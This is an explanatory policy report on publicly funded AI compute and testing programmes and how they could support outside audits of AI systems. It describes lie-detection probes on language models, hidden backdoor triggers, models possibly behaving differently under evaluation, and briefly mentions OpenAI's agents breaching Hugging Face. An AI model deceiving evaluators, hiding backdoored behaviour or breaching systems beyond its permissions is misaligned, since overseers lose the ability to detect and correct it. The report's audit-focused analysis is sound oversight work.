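# Publicly held AI infrastructure as a means of scrutiny, oversight and accountability

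## What counts as public AI infrastructure, and how it could help outsiders check AI

Public AI infrastructure consists of the computers, models, data and testing facilities for artificial intelligence that a public body owns, funds or opens to eligible outsiders. Examples include a national supercomputer on which university researchers train models and a government laboratory that tests commercial models. Governments have built such infrastructure mainly to support science and domestic industry. Private companies develop most of the leading AI systems, on machines that few others can match. Some advocates also want public infrastructure to give people outside those companies the equipment they need to find out how the systems behave.

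### The layers

Policy writers often picture AI as a stack in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. At the bottom are chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the data centres that house them. Together they supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train, run and test models. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University survey of government programmes, also counts the equipment that makes the chips as part of this layer. Public programmes usually buy chips rather than make them. The designers of Dawn, a publicly funded supercomputer at Cambridge, chose Intel's GPUs because they feared that Nvidia's software would tie them to Nvidia's hardware.

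The next component is data, which includes the text, images and records from which a model learns and the separate collections used to test it. Training turns data and compute into a model, whose weights are the numbers it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough resources can run and alter the model. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of open-source AI, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) call weights on their own "inert" because somebody still has to pay for the machines, software and engineers that turn them into a working service. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, runs the Swiss model Apertus as a service, using computing power contributed by donors in several countries.

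Testing facilities draw on all the other layers. They include testbeds (controlled settings for trying out a system), standard sets of test questions, and the institutions that run the tests. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for publicly run AI, gave the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), as its example of a public auditing service.

Few programmes cover the whole stack of data, models and computers. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, therefore grades projects on six levels of "publicness". PyTorch, programming software that Meta released for anyone to use, is on the lowest level. State-funded supercomputers are on the third. OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is on the fifth because its makers published the whole model openly but relied on commercial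 computers. Spain's Alia is on the sixth because its data, models and computers are all public.

### Ownership, funding and access

"Public" can describe who owns a computer, who pays for it or who may use it, and a computer that is public in one sense is often not public in the others. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, defines public compute only by its funding, as government spending meant to give particular groups access to computing power. The machines themselves may belong to anyone. Some states own and run them, others pay an independent body or a private partner to do so, and others give researchers vouchers to spend with commercial providers. The programmes below, all from these two surveys, differ in ownership, funding and access.

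| Programme | Who owns the machines | Where the money comes from | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI, Japan | A public body | Public funds | Public researchers and companies with AI projects |
| EuroHPC, Europe | Public bodies | Half from the EU, half from member states | EU-based researchers for half the capacity; member states allocate the rest |
| IndiaAI | The companies that bid to supply them | Public subsidy | Affiliates of the programme, at a discount for an initial 36 months |
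| NAIRR pilot, United States | Largely the companies that donate time on them | $30 million federal, $80 million private | Researchers |

People can also have access to AI infrastructure that is neither publicly owned nor publicly funded. Hugging Face, a private company, runs a website where anyone can download models. For decades, governments owned some of the world's fastest supercomputers but normally let only academics and state agencies use them, partly because the work included simulating nuclear weapons.

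Outsiders can't test an AI system without access to it. A public body can attach conditions to its funding, and those Davies and Vipra found most often were open publication and the use of particular licences. Ownership matters most when the supplier has a stake in the result. OpenAI and Anthropic donated access to their models to the NAIRR pilot, so a researcher who used that access to publish something damaging about either company would still need that company's goodwill for the next experiment.

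### Scrutiny, oversight and accountability

Scrutiny is finding out what a system does, oversight is the standing authority to supervise it, and accountability is making someone answer for the result. A recent European case involves both scrutiny and oversight, and may yet lead to accountability.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Some used it to undress children in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Outsiders scrutinised the system by working out what it was producing and on what scale, but this gave them no power over X. The European Commission has such power under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online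 platforms, and it exercised oversight by opening an investigation. Accountability would mean that the Commission or a court made the company pay or change its product. Vergnolle regards the case as a test of the law, because regulators who cannot enforce it here have little hope of enforcing it on content whose harm people dispute.

The Commission has fined X once, over a different issue. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, it fined the company 120 million euros because X's blue checkmarks misled users. This was the first fine under the act. X asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department took X's side, as Cook and Chan reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission was still arguing about whether X had to answer at all, even after it had made a finding and issued a fine under the law.

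### From a test to a consequence

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for a US agency, describes accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". Information about a system and access to it make evaluation possible, and evaluation then feeds into lawsuits, regulation or customers' choices. The case for using public infrastructure to check AI assumes such a chain, but a public computer strengthens only some of its links.

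Suppose a university group wants to know whether a company has fixed an image tool like Grok's. The group plans to test the new version on photographs of adult volunteers and count how often the tool still produces images of them undressed.

The group needs permission first. Tan and colleagues point out that companies' terms of use can restrict independent evaluation even when their purpose is commercial. A company that gives testers access may monitor what they do and can withdraw that access. Owning a supercomputer does not remove these limits. A public body has more say over a model it has paid for, because it can make access for auditors a condition of the grant. For a published model, the licence usually determines whether the group has permission, though Tan and colleagues note that Meta kept the right to revoke its licence for the Llama models.

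Next, the group needs a system to test, and it has to know that this is the version the public uses. Outsiders often cannot verify that, or rule out that the system behaves differently under evaluation. To explain failures as well as count them, the group would also want the training data and a record of how the developer adjusted the model afterwards. Companies that publish weights mostly withhold both. Public infrastructure can supply some of what the group needs, such as test collections and models whose makers have published everything, but it does not give access to a private company's own records.

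The group must then run thousands of trial edits, and a person or a second model must inspect each one. Public computing power helps directly with this, but how much depends on where the image tool runs. If it runs only on the company's servers, the company's machines make the pictures and the public computer can only sort and count them. If the weights are available, the group can do the whole job on the public machine and also study the model's internal workings. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project, already offers this for open-weight models by letting researchers run experiments on shared hardware, so they don't need their own.

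Access to chips does little for people who cannot operate them. In interviews for Davies and Vipra, officials and experts reported that most researchers need only small clusters of GPUs and that many lack the skills to use large systems well. Public programmes often employ support staff for this reason. These staff can get an auditor's software running, but designing a sound test of an image tool takes different expertise. Goodman lists training and the hiring of federal staff who can design and review evaluations as needs separate from computing.

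Finally, someone has to act on the result. The group can publish it, and customers may leave or journalists may call, but only a body with legal powers can order the company to do anything. Those powers come from legislation. Sitaraman and Parek leave regulation out of their definition of public AI because they treat it as a separate activity from building AI resources. Goodman's recommendations include both public money for computing and independent evaluations that federal agencies could require for high-risk systems.

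Public AI infrastructure could help with this last step indirectly. A government that builds and runs AI systems employs people who understand them, and Sitaraman and Parek expect some of that knowledge to reach its regulators. The Public AI Network hopes that engineers who move between public projects, regulators and companies will also bring regulators this knowledge. This is plausible, but it would take years and would work only if regulators could hire and keep such people.

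### How the idea developed

State-funded computing long predates the current debate about AI. Defence money paid for many of the early American supercomputers, and the national laboratories used them for physics and climate research. Once language models began to improve mainly by growing larger, universities could no longer afford to take part, and some of their researchers left for companies. Davies and Vipra say one result was weaker independent assessment of AI.

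The US Congress responded in 2020 by ordering a study of a shared national facility, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). A task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations worked on it for 18 months. Its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The task force named "AI auditing, testing and evaluation" among the fields that would benefit, and wanted groups concerned with privacy and civil rights to be able to use the facility for evaluations. These proposals were small parts of a plan for widening research. Trustworthy AI was one of its four goals, alongside innovation, a more diverse workforce and greater capacity. The intended users were researchers, educators and students, so an auditor would have to use the facility as a researcher.

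The phrase "public AI" seems to date from June 2023, when the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders used it in a magazine essay. The Public AI Network gave it a stricter meaning the following year. Under its definition, an AI system must be open to everyone free or at cost, the public must have ultimate control over it, and its funding must keep it from passing into private hands later. Many state programmes, including the NAIRR pilot with its donated machines, would fail at least one of these tests. The second test, which the group calls public accountability, is about whether citizens can steer a system built in their name, which is a different issue from the Grok case. A country could fully meet this test and still have no way to hold a private company accountable.

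Sitaraman and Parek sorted the programmes that existed by 2025 into four approaches, and found that many governments mix them. In "outsourced provision", the state obtains computing or models from companies, as in the NAIRR pilot and IndiaAI. This is quick, but it leaves the government dependent on its suppliers and less able to judge what they deliver. In "networked collaboration", the state funds universities and research institutes that largely run themselves, as in Canada and in New York State's Empire AI, a computing centre in Buffalo. These networks can pursue research that no company would fund, but they need large, lasting budgets to compete for staff.

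China and the United Arab Emirates follow a third approach, "state-corporate fusion", in which the government or its leaders hold stakes in AI companies. The fourth is the "public option", in which the state builds and runs a service alongside private ones, as Japan does with ABCI. This approach requires the most sustained spending and the most skill within government. The study compares the four by their effects on state expertise, dependence on companies, competition, national security and inequality. It does not cover scrutiny by outsiders separately, but the choice of approach affects that too. An auditor using outsourced machines may depend on the company being audited to supply them. Under state-corporate fusion, the government that would have to act on a bad result may own part of the company.

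Scrutiny has remained a secondary aim nearly everywhere. Most of the programmes that Davies and Vipra examined exist for research and development. According to Lawfare, the sponsors of CalCompute, a public computing reserve that California legislators proposed after the governor vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, presented it as a resource for startups and researchers. In the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the minister responsible justified up to £2 billion of spending on the grounds of scientific excellence, industrial competitiveness and "sovereign capability", meaning less reliance on other countries. One of the roadmap's ten actions concerns testing and guarantees computing time to AISI, but it also guarantees time to the Sovereign AI Unit, whose tasks include helping British companies grow. University groups and nonprofit auditors have no such guarantee and would have to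 apply under rules that direct computing time towards the country's research and innovation priorities.

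## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

An auditor who wants to use a public computer has to decide how much time on it to request. An audit is an outsider's structured check of an AI system, or of a developer's claims about it, against a stated question or standard. The computing power it needs depends on the question and on how much of the system the developer lets the auditor see. Sometimes an auditor can make up for poor access by running more tests, but some questions can't be answered that way.

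### What each level of access can answer

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, as any customer can. This is enough to find out what the system does, such as how often an image tool undresses the people in test photographs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of further access that a developer can give without showing a model's internals. The developer can switch off the safety filters, supply a version that never learned to refuse harmful requests, or show the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. An auditor can then tell whether a model is unable to help with an attack or only refuses to.

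Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the particular system under audit and works whatever the system's design. The results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, as Cen and Alur claim, only if the company gives auditors the same model as its customers and passes on the model's real answers. Auditors can also miss faults that appear only on inputs they don't try, such as a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger sets off harmful behaviour.

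At the next level of access, an auditor can see the model's probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible token before it picks one. With these probabilities (usually given as logarithms, or log-probabilities), the auditor can calculate how likely an output is, even if the model has never produced it. Suppose a model would give a particular worrying reply once in a million times. An auditor might need millions of attempts to see it by asking repeatedly, but can calculate its probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This method works only for wording that the auditor has already thought of.

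With deeper access, researchers can see a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another as they process an input. They can search these for patterns that accompany false statements, for example. Some auditors may also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own data, to test what it could do if somebody trained away its refusals. Charnock and colleagues call access grey-box when it includes probabilities, fine-tuning and some activations. White-box access adds the remaining activations and the gradients, which show how the output would change if each internal value changed slightly. An auditor with gradients can calculate which changes bring out harmful behaviour instead of guessing.

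A developer can give auditors white-box access without handing over the weights, by keeping the model on its own servers and letting auditors work through an interface. If auditors hold the weights and test the model on a public machine, the developer has no technical means of watching or stopping the tests.

Even the deepest test of a model cannot show whether the company followed its own safety rules. To check that, an auditor needs access to material such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) calls "outside-the-box" access. Training data help an auditor work out what dangerous knowledge a model may have learned. The full internal results show whether the company published only the flattering ones.

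Auditors also need time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests and mostly rely on existing ones.

The labels are unreliable. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and tool records that a business holds when it runs another company's model without access to the model's internals. A reader who learns only that an audit was "grey-box" therefore knows very little about it. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors must disclose their access and methods so that others can interpret their results properly.

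### Trading one resource for another

Companies resist giving deep access because they fear for their trade secrets and security. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access helps an auditor and whether other resources could replace it.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see of a model and outputs a verdict. They varied three resources: access (the number of the model's layers fed into the probe), data (the number of queries) and compute (the number of parameters, or learned values, in the probe). They trained and scored probes 64 times for every combination, with different random samples and starting points.

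The result is a grid of scores, with contour lines joining the combinations of resources that score equally well. Where a line runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other. If a line runs parallel to the axis for one resource, more of that resource does not improve the score.

Filling in such a grid takes full access to the models and knowledge of the right answers, neither of which a real auditor has. A regulator could still use the method to work out what auditors need before writing rules for them. The scores are minimums, since a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

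In one of the team's three tasks, which concerned fairness, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the difference between the shares of men and women a hiring tool would recommend. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data, penalising or rewarding the gap during training to vary its size. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

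This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, and more outputs make each average more precise. An agency checking hiring tools for this kind of gap would do better to press for high query limits than for the tools' weights.

Access mattered far more in the task where the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The team trained 1,500 more classifiers. To make each false answer hard to spot, they took it from the most similar input on which the classifier gave the opposite verdict with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

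Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind that answer added 0.08 on average. Access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per classifier.

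Even a supercomputer would not have helped an auditor who saw only the verdicts. The university group with the image tool could at least check whether the version it was given had been swapped by sending the same requests through an ordinary customer's account, though this method was not part of the experiment. Each classifier had only five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to large models.

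For the remaining task, lie detection, the team used four real language models whose weights anyone can download (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen), with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In transcripts from an existing collection, Liars' Bench, users asked each model whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, and the model had a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The team gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

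| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 300 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same plus five more layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. An auditor with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Nearly all the benefit of hidden-layer access came from the layer closest to the output, so an auditor who had that layer would have little reason to seek the others.

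Scores varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. With 3,000 transcripts and only the reply text, smaller probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule that gave auditors enough access to one company's model might not give them enough access to another's.

These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The team also tested them on three other kinds, in which the model denied knowing an answer it knew, chose a different multiple-choice option from its usual one, or contradicted its usual description of itself. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. For probes with access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts of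 the original kind made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse on average.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to lie, which are missing when a model lies for another reason. This weakens the case for relying on such detectors, because an auditor does not know in advance what form deception will take. A wider variety of labelled examples would probably help more than a larger number of the same kind, and a public body could pay to have them collected.

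Making the lie-detection probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. "Compute" in this study means only the size of the auditor's detector, so the result does not show that auditors need little computing power. Running the transcripts through the four models took about 7 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI processor used for one hour), and training the full set of lie-detection probes took 458. Many universities could manage that. The study does not estimate the computing power needed to have a model carry out long tasks thousands of times, which is the most demanding part of testing current systems.

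### The price of testing agents

AI agents work through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser, and every step uses tokens. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses the leaderboard's records to put the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

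Those sums pay for one attempt at each task, and agents' results vary between attempts. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the company's website, cites a benchmark on which success could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured for consistency over eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The article argues that academics, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits on what they can test. Some of the spending is avoidable, though. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $171 to test scored 42%, while one that cost $1,577 scored 40%.

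Setting the token limit too low can also make an audit underestimate what a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AISI, tests how agents' scores change with the number of tokens they may use. For cybersecurity, it measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. An evaluator who stopped at the lower limit would have reported that these models were much less dangerous. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit. But in cybersecurity and programming, AISI found that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week.

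Most single runs are still affordable. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports an average of about $10 per run at the 50-million-token limit and a maximum below $60. Very long tasks cost far more. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), one run of MirrorCode, a test in which a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code, cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Epoch AI's leaderboard version has 30 tasks with three attempts at each. If every attempt cost as much as that run, which was among the largest, testing a single model would cost $234,000.

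*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given level of performance fell. Evaluators can shrink a fixed set of questions by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the Hugging Face article puts the best saving for agent tests at a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes predicting from an agent's behaviour partway through a task whether it will succeed, and stopping the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. This works for ranking models, but an auditor who stopped a long task early would miss any harmful act near the end.

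Much of the money spent on testing goes to the companies whose models are being tested, which charge per token. Time on a public computer does not cover those charges, but it can provide the processors that agents need for some tests. MLE-Bench, for example, has agents train models for 75 data-science competitions. One pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which account for about $2,700 of the roughly $5,500 total cost.

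A public programme to support audits of private models would therefore need to budget for model fees as well as machines. It could also save other evaluators money by publishing complete records of its runs. According to Hugging Face's article, developers, academics, auditors and journalists now often pay separately for largely the same tests.

### Rare failures

Some failures are too rare to show up in a few runs. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that chance to reach 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p. An audit therefore needs 2,995 trials for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials, and about 3 million for one that occurs once in a million.

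At $10 a run, 2,995 trials would cost about $30,000 and 3 million would cost $30 million, more than any auditor could afford. Yet if a company's agent handled 10 million tasks a day, its customers would encounter the one-in-a-million failure about ten times a day.

The most demanding tests involve far fewer trials than this. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, with up to 100 million tokens each, and the model completed the attack in three of them. Ten attempts were enough to prove that the model could complete the attack, but they would be poor evidence that a model is safe. Even if a model failed all ten, that would rule out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

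Auditors also have to recognise the failure. A one-in-1,000 fault would appear in about three of 2,995 transcripts, but a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts would also raise about 30 false alarms. For the one-in-a-million fault, three real cases would appear in about three million transcripts, along with about 30,000 false alarms.

The assumption of independent trials is also optimistic. A backdoor that needs a particular phrase will never appear in tests that lack the phrase, whether the auditor runs 3,000 or 3 million. Access to the model's internals can help where more computing power cannot. Charnock and colleagues report that attacks on a model's internal states have uncovered dangerous capabilities that testing through inputs and outputs missed entirely. Such methods improve the odds of finding a fault, but a search that finds none does not prove that there are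 none.

### AI Assurance Levels

Auditors cannot test everything, so people who rely on an audit need to know how far to trust it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. At each higher level, the auditors examine more of the company and rely less on what it tells them. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

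| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas that the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
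| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised chips or monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

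After an AAL-1 audit, auditors might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could report that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. They would also check that the model under audit is the one in public use, partly by comparing the statistical signatures of the two, which is a practical way to detect the kind of swap that Goyal and colleagues simulated.

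The levels apply to companies because a sound test of one model can give a false impression of the firm that made it. A developer might sell a model with strong safeguards while its staff use a more capable one with fewer safeguards. An AAL-1 audit of the first model would reveal little about the second.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research but might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if heavy investment began soon. Scrutiny of at least one serious incident has fallen far short of AAL-2. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation of the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted six days.

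Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from demand for it. If the paper's estimates are roughly right, free computing would make a basic audit only a little cheaper. Running one model's share of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $36,000, or 12% of the lowest estimate for AAL-1. Most of the rest presumably pays for skilled staff. Computing could make up a larger share of the cost in future, and Brundage and colleagues warn that extra spending on it may cancel out the savings from automation.

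They want an industry of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly so that the system does not depend entirely on government expertise. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company under audit has to pay, which makes public money harder to avoid. They think governments would probably have to take part at AAL-4, because such audits need legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. These audits could be used, for example, to check whether the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

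## Public computing programmes: who gets time, and how far they trail private companies

An auditor who knows how many GPU-hours a test needs must still find someone to provide them. Public computing programmes could, but most choose projects for their scientific or economic value, and hardly any reserve time for checking AI systems. Their machines are also falling further behind those of private companies.

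### From a budget to a grant

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the easiest programme to trace from purchase to user. Its first phase cost £300 million, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), and paid for Dawn at Cambridge and the larger Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,444 GPUs, which would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran continuously. The real figure is lower because of repairs and gaps between jobs.

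UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, awards much of this time through three routes, listed in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Two government bodies have their own routes.

| Route | Who may apply | Largest grant | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | 0.02% |
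| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | 0.04% |
| AI Open Access | Anyone working in the listed fields | 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | 2.9% |
| Dedicated tracks | AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit | Not published | Unknown |

The Gateway route suits a small audit. UKRI accepts applications at any time and decides promptly, and the 10,000 GPU-hours would cover five runs of MLE-Bench, a data-science test that takes 1,800 GPU-hours per run. The largest open-access grant is enough to run 160 GPUs continuously for a year. It would be worth about $2.1 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by MLE-Bench's costs.

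UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year. That is enough for five projects of the largest size or 160 of the smallest, which get 50,000 hours each. Applicants had to fit one of six priorities: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Testing AI systems was not among them. The first priority included new algorithms and software tools, so a group with a new auditing method might have qualified. A group that wanted to run standard tests on a commercial chatbot would have struggled, because reviewers scored proposals partly on ambition and novelty, and a good audit often repeats earlier work. The 2025 pilot call was slightly more open to such projects, since its priorities included fundamental AI research and national security.

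UKRI also asked applicants to show that they had used GPUs before and could not make progress without more of them. This favours established machine-learning groups. A civil rights organisation with a good research question but no engineers would need a university partner.

UKRI had each applicant review up to five other applicants' proposals, and rejected anyone who didn't submit their reviews. It sorted the proposals into three tiers, gave computing time to the top tier first, and drew lots between proposals of similar merit when there wasn't enough time for all of them. UKRI and the government's business and science department made the final decision. Drawing lots between close competitors is a sensible way to fund research, since an unlucky applicant can try again next year, but it is less useful for an auditor who has to report before a product goes on sale.

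The timetable is a bigger obstacle. Applications closed on 17 July 2026 and the first projects could start on 24 August, more than five weeks later. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to complete their work. Anyone who wants to test models before release therefore needs to have computing time allocated already. Even then, UKRI can pause a project if the government needs the machine for something more urgent. The government has said it will use AIRR in this way for public health threats and security emergencies, so the same power could give investigators quick access after a serious AI incident.

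A grant provides computing time but no cash. Universities have to pay their staff and any fees for using a private company's model from other funds. Businesses and other non-academic bodies also have to comply with subsidy law. For a small organisation doing industrial research, the free computing can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. If a small audit firm asked for 50,000 GPU-hours and UKRI valued them at $75,000, or $1.50 each, the firm would have to put in at least $32,000 of its own.

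### AISI's own track

The UK government has solved the timing problem for one tester, AISI. The government's compute roadmap guarantees the institute a dedicated track for computing time, which the institute allocates according to its needs without competing in UKRI's calls. AISI can use this time to evaluate models, attack them in search of weaknesses (red-teaming) and study the risks from frontier systems.

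The government has not published the size of this track. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, welcomed the roadmap in 2025 but said the plans for allocating time needed more detail. Even one per cent of Isambard-AI's hours would keep 54 GPUs running all year, or be enough for about 265 passes of MLE-Bench.

However, those hours belong to AISI, a government body. It seems free to lend some to a university group or a nonprofit auditor, but the roadmap does not require it to. The other dedicated track goes to the Sovereign AI Unit, which exists to build up the British AI industry and has a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

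### Programmes in the United States and Europe

None of the other large programmes gives testers even this much, and some are much closer than others to supplying any computing time.

| Programme | Position in December 2026 | Published share of time or projects for testing, auditing or safety |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR, UK | Running and expanding | None; AISI's track has no stated size |
| NAIRR, United States | Pilot turning into a permanent service | None |
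| CalCompute, California | Law passed, no machine | None |
| Empire AI, New York | Second machine running since August | None; a consultant's count sorts projects by industry |
| EuroHPC, Europe | Running and adding new centres | None known |

In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to run NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre, with help from the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), its job is to run a single website for applicants, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply the machines.

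The award is $7 million a year, which is enough to pay for an organisation but not a large computer. In 2023 the programme's task force had asked for about $430 million a year to build and run the whole resource. NAIRR therefore still relies on its partners' contributions. NSF counts more than 25 private partners and over 800 research projects since 2024, but does not say how many of those projects tested AI systems.

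One of NAIRR's four official goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". NSF's list of company pledges to the pilot gives some idea of how much priority this goal has had. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. This is the only pledge with a dollar value meant specifically for such work, and it makes up less than 2% of the roughly $57 million in pledges listed with one. IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for testing safety. Anthropic offered ten researchers access to its Claude model, but for projects on climate change.

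Credits of this kind are still worth having because they pay for use of the donor's own models, which time on a public computer cannot provide, though they work only on those models. Testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs roughly $800, so $1 million would cover about 1,250 such tests. UCR Research Computing's *KB008* (2026), a guide for researchers at the University of California, Riverside, explains that newcomers can first get a small "startup" project to try out their code before applying for a larger grant.

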